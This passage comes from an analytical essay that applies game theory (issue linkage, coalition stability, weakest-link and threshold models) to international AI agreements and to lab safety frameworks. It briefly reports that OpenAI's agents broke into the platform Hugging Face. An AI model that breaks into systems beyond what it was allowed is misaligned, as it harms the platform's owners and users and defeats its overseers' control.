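| Square of the total (complements) | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Separate agreements have to deter both breaking one promise and breaking both, so they need the higher figure in each row. A linked agreement has to deter only breaking both. With substitutes, linking lowers the required discount factor from 0.46 to 0.41, even though the two promises are identical, because cheating on both brings less than twice the benefit of cheating on one, and losing both hurts more than twice as much as losing one. A party with a discount factor of 0.43 would break either promise on its own but keep the pair. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* applies the same reasoning to firms, and gives taxes, managers' incentives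 and imperfect financial markets as reasons why an extra dollar of profit may matter less to a firm that is already doing well.

Incident reports and access for outside evaluators may be substitutes of this kind. Either gives a government some warning of what its rival's models can do, so it could manage with one but would have no such warning if it lost both.

Limits on computing power and limits on the pace of development look more like complements, because extra chips are worth more to a party that is also training in secret. Linking complements does no harm in the table, since a party could break both promises at once whether or not the agreements were linked. An earlier version of the work, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, argued instead that linking complements reduces enforcement power.

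Spagnolo finds that linking does harm in one case, when it stops a government from handing two complementary issues to independent agencies that cannot coordinate a breach. Dividing the issues this way keeps the government from breaking both promises together, which lowers the requirement in the table from 0.67 to 0.58. If the agencies stay separate but a breach by either one still ends both agreements, the requirement falls further, to 0.47.

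In Spagnolo's model, a law that requires parliament to debate and approve any change to an agency's mandate is enough to make the division credible. That might work for two civilian regulators in a democracy. A rival seems unlikely to rely on it to prevent a secret military programme, because a government would not bring such a programme to parliament.

### Moving enforcement power or creating more

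In the first example, incident reporting had more deterrence than it needed because a party could only keep the promise or break it. Negotiators can often make a promise stricter, and they have reason to do so until no excess deterrence remains. Limão examines what linking issues can achieve at that point.

Suppose each promise has a strictness *x* between 0 and 1. Keeping it is worth 2*x* − *x*² a year to each party. Breaking it gains a party 1.5*x*² once if the promise is about incident reporting, and 4*x*² if it is a pace limit. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.5, at which a yearly loss starting next year is worth one year's loss today. The strictest promises they can sustain separately, and the best pair they can sustain together, are:

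| | Reporting | Pace limit | Yearly value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Linked | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.63 |

Linking makes each party slightly better off overall, but the pace limit becomes stricter only because the parties relax the reporting rules. Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement and shows that linking can do nothing more when the two policies are independent. Limão also cites an experiment by Phillips and Mason in which linking two markets likewise raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other. The link may also be hard to get through a legislature, because if one group benefits from incident reports and another from the pace limit, the first will oppose it.

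Linking can also create enforcement, so that both promises become stricter. In Limão's model, two countries set tariffs and tax a polluting industry. A country that raises its tariff expands its own industry and its pollution, so it then has less to gain from cutting its pollution tax. Breaking both agreements is therefore worth less than the sum of breaking each one alone. This is the same logic as Spagnolo's substitutes, though Limão calls the two policies strategic complements, because Limão compares the policies themselves and Spagnolo compares the payoffs from them.

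This happens only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. Market access for AI services and safety rules for AI developers might fit the model. A government that shut out foreign AI services would send business to its own labs, and would then have more reason to keep those labs safe. The harm from a serious accident could easily cross borders. The other two conditions are more doubtful, especially where a government treats its labs as national champions and weighs their profits heavily against the risk.

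### Requiring agreements to cover both issues

Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call a requirement to link issues a tie-in. Under a tie-in, countries may still choose their partners, but they must cooperate with them on every issue or on none. The model has three countries that trade with each other and share the same pollution. It treats signed agreements as binding, so a country can walk away from the talks but cannot cheat after signing.

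Bundling makes a deal harder to break when it stops a state from accepting only the part it likes. If state C could join a chip-trading agreement without accepting a pace limit, it might do so and leave A and B to limit their pace alone. If the two are bundled, C has to accept both or lose both.

The same rule can also break up an agreement that would otherwise have held. Here is an example with invented payoffs:

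| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on chips and pacing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B cooperate on both, without C | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| A and B cooperate on chips only, without C | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| No agreement | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If C walks out while a tie-in is in force, A and B can only cooperate on both issues or on neither. They choose both, because 7 is better than 5, and C ends up with 11. Knowing this, C leaves. Without the tie-in, A and B would respond to C's exit by trading chips and dropping the pace limit, which gives them 8 each and leaves C with 6. C therefore stays, provided no other partial deal is more attractive. Conconi and Perroni conclude that countries need to be able to trade across issues, but that forcing them to do so can remove the response that keeps everyone in.

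In their model, a tie-in is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with trade and outsiders can easily free ride. Incident reporting resembles this case, since it is cheap and two countries would find it useful even if a third stayed out. A tie-in is more likely to hurt when environmental rules are expensive to follow and free riding is harder because the remaining countries would gain little from following the rules without the others. A strict pace limit resembles this case, because few states would want to hold back while a rival raced ahead.

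A deal can cover several issues without making a breach on one affect the others. Conconi describes a comparison by Horn and colleagues of 14 European and 14 American trade agreements. The European agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's mandate, such as labour and the environment, but many of these were not legally enforceable. An unenforceable AI chapter in a trade agreement would add nothing to the deterrence in the first table.

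### False alarms

The calculations so far assume that a party always knows whether its rival has cheated. But an inspector may misread a log, or a routine failure may look like a concealed incident. Suppose each of two issues has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and any alarm permanently ends the agreement covering that issue. If the agreements are separate, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent. Linking them raises it to 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²), because either alarm ends both. After ten years, each separate agreement has a 60 per cent chance of still being in force, compared with 36 per cent for the bundle.

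Thomas makes the same point with two markets that each have a 1/4 chance of a bad shock. Linking them raises the chance that cooperation fails in both from 1/16 to 7/16 and removes the possibility that it fails in only one.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party has less to lose by ending a deal that may soon end anyway. In the bundle, a party with a discount factor of 0.7 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.7 × 0.9025, or 0.632. That is just below the 7/11 (about 0.636) it needs, so it now breaks both promises. It would have kept the reporting agreement if the two agreements had been separate.

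A dispute over what the parties agreed to can do the same damage as a faulty inspection. Because Beijing and Washington read the Busan truce differently, a new American export control can look like cheating to Beijing and ordinary policy to Washington.

The most useful remedy is proportionate punishment. Thomas studied firms that see their sales fall and can't tell whether a rival has cut its price or demand has dropped. Since demand will sometimes be the cause, the firms should punish no more than deterrence requires. When they link two markets, they do best to respond more mildly to a bad result in one market and more harshly to bad results in both.

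This rescues the bundle in the example. Suppose an alarm about incident reporting suspends both agreements for about four months, an alarm about the pace limit suspends them for three years and nine months, and only both alarms together end them for good. If real cheating always sets off the alarm for the promise broken, these suspensions are just long enough to deter a party with a discount factor of 0.7 from breaking either promise alone, and it will not break both. False alarms then make the bundle worth about 9 per cent less to each party than it would be with perfect monitoring.

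But Thomas also found cases where linking markets does not raise profits. If false alarms are rare in both markets, a firm can cheat in one, expect no alarm in the other, and blame its rival's poor sales on bad luck. Harsher punishment for alarms in both markets does little to deter a firm that expects to trigger only one.

Better verification also helps. If the parties cut the chance of a false alarm from 5 to 1 per cent on each issue, the bundle's yearly risk falls to 2 per cent. In the example, even a rate just under 4.7 per cent would let the harsh rule work again. Larger bundles need more accurate monitoring, because each issue adds another possible false alarm. With five issues at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 23 per cent. Parties can reduce the rate by investigating before they respond, but the delay gives a real cheat more time to pull ahead.

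Finally, the parties can keep emergency safety channels outside the bundle. A hotline for AI incidents is most valuable when relations are bad, and closing it would remove one of the best ways to find out whether an alarm was false. But if incident reporting is removed from the bundle in the first example, its spare deterrence is lost, and the pace limit again needs a discount factor of 0.75. Negotiators would have to replace that deterrence, perhaps with tariff cuts or chip licences. They could also allow a party to suspend routine reports during a dispute, but not urgent warnings.

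The United States and China have not clearly settled whether their AI channel would stay open during a trade dispute. The channel was one part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Announcing these measures together does not protect the AI channel if the trade talks fail. A written commitment to keep it open during trade disputes would require very little of either side.

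## How many parties will stay in a voluntary agreement?

A party that leaves a two-party deal ends it, but a party that leaves a ten-party deal can hope that the other nine will carry on without it. Economists first worked this problem out for cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry in which some firms agree to cut output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In this industry, outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had remarked that the organiser of a merger would get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

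But a cartel can survive even though outsiders earn more. A firm that leaves produces more, which lowers the price for everyone, including itself. It should therefore compare its present profit with what it would earn after leaving, and not with what outsiders earn now. For a coalition of *k* members, this gives two conditions:

- The coalition is internally stable if each member gets at least as much as it would get as an outsider to a coalition of *k* − 1.
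- It is externally stable if each outsider gets at least as much as it would get as a member of a coalition of *k* + 1.

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In one example that d'Aspremont and colleagues give, the only stable cartel has three firms whenever the industry has more than three. With ten firms in the industry, their formulas give each cartel member a profit of 0.1279, which would fall to 0.1275 if it left. Each outsider earns 0.1308, which would fall to 0.1302 if it joined. If all ten firms took part, each would earn 0.167, but each would gain by leaving.

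Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took up the same problem for environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce.

### Ten parties, of which four hold back

*International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) credits the simplest treaty model to later work by Barrett. Suppose ten identical parties can each exercise restraint over AI. Restraint lowers the payoff of the party that exercises it by 3.5 and raises every party's payoff, including its own, by 1. A party acting alone would lose 2.5, so it has no incentive to hold back. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

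Parties first decide whether to join, and the coalition then does whatever is best for its members as a group. In a coalition of *m* members, one member's restraint adds *m* to the group's total welfare and subtracts 3.5, so the coalition chooses restraint only if it has at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
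|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

At four members, an exit would leave three, who would stop holding back. The party that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays. At five, an exit would leave four, who would carry on, so leaving raises a member's payoff from 1.5 to 4. The same is true at every larger size, because one exit never stops the others. Four is therefore the only stable size at which the coalition acts. (Coalitions of two or fewer also pass the test, but only because they do nothing and one more member would make no difference.)

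The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, for a total of 26. Full participation would give the ten parties a total of 65.

The four members stay only because the others would stop if one of them left. If the pact instead bound each member to hold back regardless of what the others did, joining would always mean giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 1, and nobody would join. *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) makes this point about treaties that fix each member's obligations in advance. Similarly, a lab's unconditional safety promise may be worth making for its own sake, but it gives no other lab a reason to join.

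### When restraint gets cheaper

The stable size is the cost of restraint rounded up to a whole number, which leads to an odd result:

| Cost of restraint | Stable size | Total gain | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The coalition includes nearly every party when there is little to gain from it, and shrinks to a few members as the potential gain grows. Lowering the cost of restraint can even reduce the total gain. If better tools cut the cost from 3.5 to 2.9, three members would be enough, so one of the four would leave and the total gain would fall from 26 to 21.3. The problem disappears only when the cost falls below 1, because each party would then hold back without any agreement.

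This result depends on the parties settling who joins, but all ten would rather be outsiders, and nothing in the model determines which four join. Hong and Karp also consider parties that each join with the same probability. In equilibrium, a party's expected gain from being the decisive fourth member equals its expected loss from joining needlessly. It gains 0.5 if exactly three others join and loses 2.5 if four or more others do. At a cost of 3.5, each party therefore joins with a probability of about 11 per cent, and the coalition reaches four members less than 2 per cent of the time. At a cost of 1.1, when two members are enough, each joins with a probability of about 35 per cent, and the coalition acts 92 per cent of the time. So a very low cost of restraint does help if nobody can arrange who joins.

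### Barrett's result and the treaties that exist

Barrett found, both in a model like the one above and in a repeated game, that self-enforcing treaties can improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the main model in the literature, where costs and benefits are curves instead of straight lines. They found that with five or more countries, a stable treaty has two, three or four members. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, state that stable coalitions are generally either small, or large in cases where full cooperation would add little. Barrett called this pattern the paradox of cooperation.

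Real treaties look much bigger than the model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries and that more than three quarters have over five. This doesn't refute Barrett, because a treaty can attract many members by requiring little more than they would have done anyway. In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The White House Accord, with six companies, is also larger than the model would predict, but a self-policing accord may not require much of its members.

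Harstad offers another explanation, which allows large treaties to achieve a lot. Suppose a treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in green technology. If one country stays out, the others expect it back at the next round of talks, so they sign only a short agreement. Short agreements discourage investment, because the country with the best technology will have to make the biggest cuts in the next round. Countries join to avoid this outcome. If the treaty also fixed investment, this threat would disappear and the coalition would shrink to a few members. A pact that limited training runs but left safety research to each lab might work similarly, but only if the labs expected the best-prepared among them to face the strictest terms next time.

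### Foreseeing who leaves next

The stability test assumes that when one party leaves, everyone else stays. Some economists assume instead that a single exit makes the whole agreement collapse. In that case all ten parties in the example would stay, since leaving would mean giving up 6.5 for nothing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) explains that farsighted stability lies between these two assumptions. A party considering leaving works out who would leave next and judges its exit by the final outcome.

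The idea comes from the game theorist Michael Chwe. In the version that Karp and Zhao use, one outcome indirectly dominates another if a chain of single moves leads from the second to the first, and each party that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it faces when its turn comes. Applied to exits from the ten-party coalition, this gives:

| Members now | A member gets by staying | Further exits would stop at | A member that left would end up with |
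|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

If a party left a coalition of eight, others would follow until only four members remained, and the party that left first would end up with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying. So a coalition of eight holds, and it produces 52 of the possible 65. A coalition of ten doesn't hold, because a party could leave knowing that the exits would stop at eight.

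A coalition of four also remains stable, although everyone would be better off with eight. A single outsider won't join the four because it would expect to be worse off in a coalition of five. If four outsiders joined together and could rely on each other, each one's payoff would rise from 4 to 4.5. Theoretical work has found the same difference between joining alone and joining as a group. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018) show in *International Environmental Agreements—The Role of Foresight* that farsighted agreements can be much larger than earlier models allowed, but are not always Pareto efficient. According to *International environmental agreements: coordinated action under foresight*, stable agreements are always efficient when groups of countries can join or leave together.

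All this assumes that nobody replaces a party that leaves. If one of the eight left, an outsider that foresaw the coalition shrinking to four would do better to take its place, since it would get 4.5 instead of 4. A member that counted on being replaced would therefore leave, expecting to get 8. The coalition of four has the same weakness. Foresight therefore helps most when the party that leaves has no obvious substitute, which is truer of China or the United States than of one mid-sized lab among many.

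Some results on large farsighted coalitions depend on strong assumptions. *Toward Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Osmani, 2011) uses a climate model with 16 unequal regions and finds that two coalitions could together include about two thirds of them. But it assumes that no region will free ride, because a farsighted region knows others would copy it. Osmani bases this assumption on experiments with people and acknowledges that they were not about countries.

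In Ray and Vohra's work on farsighted stability, an outcome is stable if no group can start a chain of moves that ends in an outcome all its members prefer. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Does the grand coalition form?* that definitions like this identify which agreements could last, but not whether the parties would ever reach them. In Heitzig's model, blocs can sign agreements with each other, an agreement lapses if a bloc that signed it breaks up, and the signatories share the gains through unlimited side payments. An agreement that includes everyone then lasts once the parties have reached it. They certainly reach it if there are only three of them, or if no party prefers some smaller arrangement to any version of the full one. Otherwise they may never reach it, because a party that is doing well under the present arrangement can veto a settlement that divides the gains differently. Governments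 rarely make large side payments, so the obstacles are probably greater in practice than in the model.

### Few and unequal parties

A model with ten identical parties fits frontier AI poorly. Suppose instead that two leading states do most of the dangerous development. When either holds back, every party gains 5, but that state loses 6. Each of the eight smaller parties can also hold back, losing 0.5 and giving every party only 0.25. A pact between the two leaders gives each of them 10 − 6 = 4. If one left, the other would stop holding back, so neither leaves. No smaller party joins, because it would lose 0.5 to gain 0.25. The stable coalition has only two of the ten parties, but it produces a total net benefit of 88, compared with 104 under full participation.

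So the small coalitions that treaty models predict are less discouraging for AI than for climate, as long as the right few parties join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach. It would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council, and it favours limiting the number of parties to keep the arrangement responsive and flexible.

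Inequality can also make larger coalitions stable. Finus and McGinty show that even full participation can be stable without side payments, and bring very large gains, if the parties that benefit most from cooperation are also those that give up the least by cooperating. AI doesn't obviously fit this condition. The leader in a race probably gives up the most by slowing down, and there is no clear reason to expect it to benefit most from everyone else's safety.

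With side payments, a coalition can be stable under many more kinds of inequality among its members. It can keep them all only if they together get at least as much as the sum of what each would get by leaving on its own. Ten identical parties get 65 together, but each could get 9 by leaving, which adds up to 90. Redistributing the gains therefore can't keep them all in. Redistribution may work among unequal parties, and a concession on another AI issue could serve as the side payment.

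Parties may also disagree about whether restraint is good at all. One government may see faster AI progress as a benefit and another as a danger, and each may spend heavily to undo what the other does. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2023) analyses goods that some parties want and others don't. In its model, full participation is stable unless the parties are identical or nearly so, mainly because an agreement lets them avoid a wasteful contest. This is one of the more hopeful results for AI, but it hasn't been tested on AI agreements.

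### Outsiders that overtake

A country that ignores a climate treaty gets cleaner air at other countries' expense. A lab or state that ignores a pacing agreement may also take the members' customers or overtake them militarily. To include this in the ten-party example, suppose that each outsider that keeps racing costs every member that holds back some further amount:

| Loss to each member from each outsider | Smallest coalition that would act | Each member then gets |
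|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5 |

With a loss of 1, six members would each get 6 − 3.5 − 4 = −1.5 and would abandon restraint, so a pact needs at least seven. With a loss of 6, even nine members would abandon restraint rather than let the tenth party race ahead. Full participation is then stable because a party that left would end the restraint it hoped to benefit from, so nobody can free ride. But any one party can prevent the whole agreement by refusing to join.

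*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a limit on the computing power used to train a model, signed by China and the NATO countries. The danger is that a non-signatory that was well behind acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and so recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. That is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. The short notice period would give members time to stay ahead of a newcomer, but would also let a member that simply wanted to race leave quickly.

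Some AI issues still resemble the climate case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an incentive to free-ride on other actors' investments in safety. If labs paid into a fund for safety research and published the results, a lab that paid nothing could use them without harming the contributors, and the fund would probably end up with few members. Pacing is different because an outsider harms the members, so a pact lasts only if it includes everyone who could catch up soon.

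We therefore can't infer much about AI from the treaty models' limit of two to four members. In AI, the stable number depends on how many parties can build frontier models and how much one of them can gain while the others wait. But the reason for the limit still applies, even to farsighted parties. A party will leave once it expects the others to keep the agreement without it, unless it has another reason to stay. The United States and China could hardly expect that of each other, but a smaller lab in a large industry pact could expect it of the other members.

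## How can one holdout unravel an agreement?

A coalition can hold together because each member believes the others would give up if it pulled out. That belief also makes the coalition fragile, since one party's refusal to join can bring down the rest of the agreement. The holdout's carelessness may cancel out everyone else's safeguards. A member that can't compete with an unbound holdout may leave, and its exit may drive out another. If the rules require unanimity, the holdout can veto the agreement, and if the agreement is a package, its objection to one issue can hold up all the others.

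### The least careful lab

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so high walls elsewhere protect nobody. Some AI safeguards work like this. A person who wants help making a biological weapon will use whichever capable model is easiest to trick. If four labs' models refuse and a fifth lab's equally capable model helps, the four refusals do very little to stop that person.

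Suppose five labs each choose a level of safeguards from 0 to 10, and the lowest level chosen sets the protection everyone gets. Each level of protection adds 3 to every lab's payoff, and each level of safeguards a lab adopts subtracts 1 from its own payoff. If all five choose 10, each gets 30 − 10 = 20. If lab E chooses 2, the other four each get 6 − 10 = −4 by staying at 10, or 6 − 2 = 4 by dropping to 2. They drop to 2, and each gets 16 less than if all five had chosen 10.

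E has lost 16 as well, so it isn't a free rider. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less when it depends on the weakest contribution than when it depends on the total, because nobody can enjoy more protection than they provide. A lab with these payoffs would hold out only if it expected another lab to be careless. But if safeguards cost E 4 per level, it would choose 0 regardless. The other four would gain 80 in total if E went to 10, and E would need only a little over 10 in compensation.

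Distrust alone can badly damage an agreement. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid people according to their own effort and the lowest effort in their group. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort soon fell to the bottom of the scale, although everyone would have earned more if all had chosen the highest effort. Most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest effort. Two governments may therefore find this kind of problem easier than a dozen labs would.

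Accidents follow a different pattern, because each lab adds its own risk. Suppose a careful lab has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance:

| Careless labs out of five | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 67% |

One careless lab does a lot of harm here, but it destroys less than a third of what the five could achieve if all were careful, so the other four still have good reason to keep their safeguards.

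Even for misuse risks, a developer outside the agreement removes the protection only once its model is capable enough to be dangerous. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap at a few months between the leading American companies and six to 12 months between American and Chinese models. Safeguards at the leading labs can provide roughly that much time to prepare before a careless competitor catches up.

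### How one exit leads to the next

Suppose labs A, B, C and D have a pacing agreement and E stays out. Each member loses customers to every outsider and can tolerate only so many. A can tolerate none, B one, C two and D three.

| What has happened | Outsiders | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| E stays out | 1 | A, which tolerates 0 |
| A leaves | 2 | B, which tolerates 1 |
| B leaves | 3 | C, which tolerates 2 |
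| C leaves | 4 | D, which tolerates 3 |

If A tolerated one outsider, nobody would leave and four of the five labs would still be pacing. If A tolerated none but B tolerated two, A would leave and the other three would stay.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same arithmetic for riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so all 100 riot. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would think they were very different. Similarly, the collapse of a pact doesn't show that most of its members wanted to leave.

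### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply to models that have them. In all three, some safeguards depend on what rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

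That last condition limits a cascade. If OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on a ten-point scale and a careless rival's are at 3, OpenAI can only lower its own to just above 3. A second lab with the same clause could follow but would have to stop there too. The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI more for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps people build weapons, a second lax model may add little risk. But a second careless lab raises the yearly risk of an accident in the example from 23 to 38 per cent, so an honest assessment would rule out the change.

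The clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the framework by August, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and its Astra model neared the critical threshold for hacking.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may consider what else is publicly available. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't add the condition that its own safeguards must remain stronger.

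Google also leaves rivals' models out of the corresponding rule on releasing a model that can automate AI research. This fits the difference between misuse and accidents, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make Google's own model safer. However, in both cases Google may compare itself with rivals when judging whether it protects a model well enough against theft.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, replaced that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry,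 which it says "we cannot commit to following" alone. For "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
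- **All its close competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

One careless competitor close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, so in this respect Anthropic is like lab A, which tolerates no outsiders. Lack of evidence that a competitor is careful has the same effect. If four competitors are close behind and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence that each is careful, the second promise applies only 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic would still keep its other safety plans, and it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that these promises don't cover.

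The promises could soon matter, because in November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it also uses to define "highly capable". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this claim on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

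### Realism or a race to the bottom?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

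The treaty models partly support this defence because a promise to match careful rivals, unlike an unconditional promise, rewards them for being careful. But the reward works only if rivals want Anthropic to slow down and can prove that their own safeguards are strong. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Critics think the labs are giving each other excuses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite conditions that depend on competitors. Its reviewers say this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". GovAI, a research centre, sees value in a company being honest about its constraints but warns that others may use Anthropic's change to justify weakening their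 own commitments. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, so its example is influential.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode counted the change among several signs that Anthropic was drifting from its mission. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing choices that had been costly for the company, including its delay of Mythos. There is also some dispute about what Anthropic gave up. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that an early description of such policies did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read its promise to delay "if needed" as applying only if other groups delayed too.

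It is hard to tell whether a cascade is under way. OpenAI published its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, but the two companies face the same investors and political climate, which could have prompted both decisions. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless rivals rather than responding to one. This is worrying because an agreement can unravel without any holdout if each lab relaxes its promises because it expects the others to do so.

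At the end of November 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though no rival had promised to do the same. Amodei believes such examples lead competitors to raise their own standards. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

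A lab that will act alone can bring in one that needs only one other lab to go first, and those two can bring in a third that needs two. Anthropic's policy suggests how far this might go. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Practices that are easy to adopt can probably spread this way. A six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, but it doesn't show that any lab would accept a year's delay while its rivals kept training.

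### When everyone has a veto

Some agreements take effect only if every party accepts. Suppose ten parties each have an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting:

| Acceptances needed | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|
| All ten | 35% |
| At least nine | 74% |
| At least eight | 93% |

Assuming that parties decide independently often makes unanimous acceptance look less likely than it is. If the same events shaped every party's decision, the parties might all accept or all refuse together, and the chance that all accept could be as high as 90 per cent.

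A party with a veto can also demand concessions in return for signing. Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to each of the ten parties, and nine have signed. The tenth can demand up to 4 from each of the others, or 36 in total. It would lose 4 if the deal collapsed, so the others might refuse, but only if they know that it wants the agreement. They can't distinguish a party that pretends to object from one that really does. Since the last party to sign has the most leverage, each has a reason to wait.

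Combining issues in a package gives parties more chances to block an agreement. If each of ten parties has a 99 per cent chance of accepting the terms on one issue, and their decisions are independent, all ten accept 90 per cent of the time. If a package contains three such issues and any refusal blocks it, there are 30 chances to refuse, and the parties agree on the whole package only 74 per cent of the time.

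### The fissile-material talks

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum of 65 states that negotiates arms-control treaties, decides by consensus. In December 1993, the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Over the next thirty years, the conference held only a few weeks of talks on such a treaty, in 1998.

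For several years the main obstacle was a dispute over another issue. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on preventing an arms race in space, and the United States refused. Because the members had to agree on a whole programme of work, they negotiated on neither subject.

In May 2009, the members finally adopted a programme that included the fissile-material talks. Pakistan then blocked them from carrying it out, objecting that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks. India had also won the right in 2008 to import uranium for its civilian reactors, which freed more of its own uranium for weapons.

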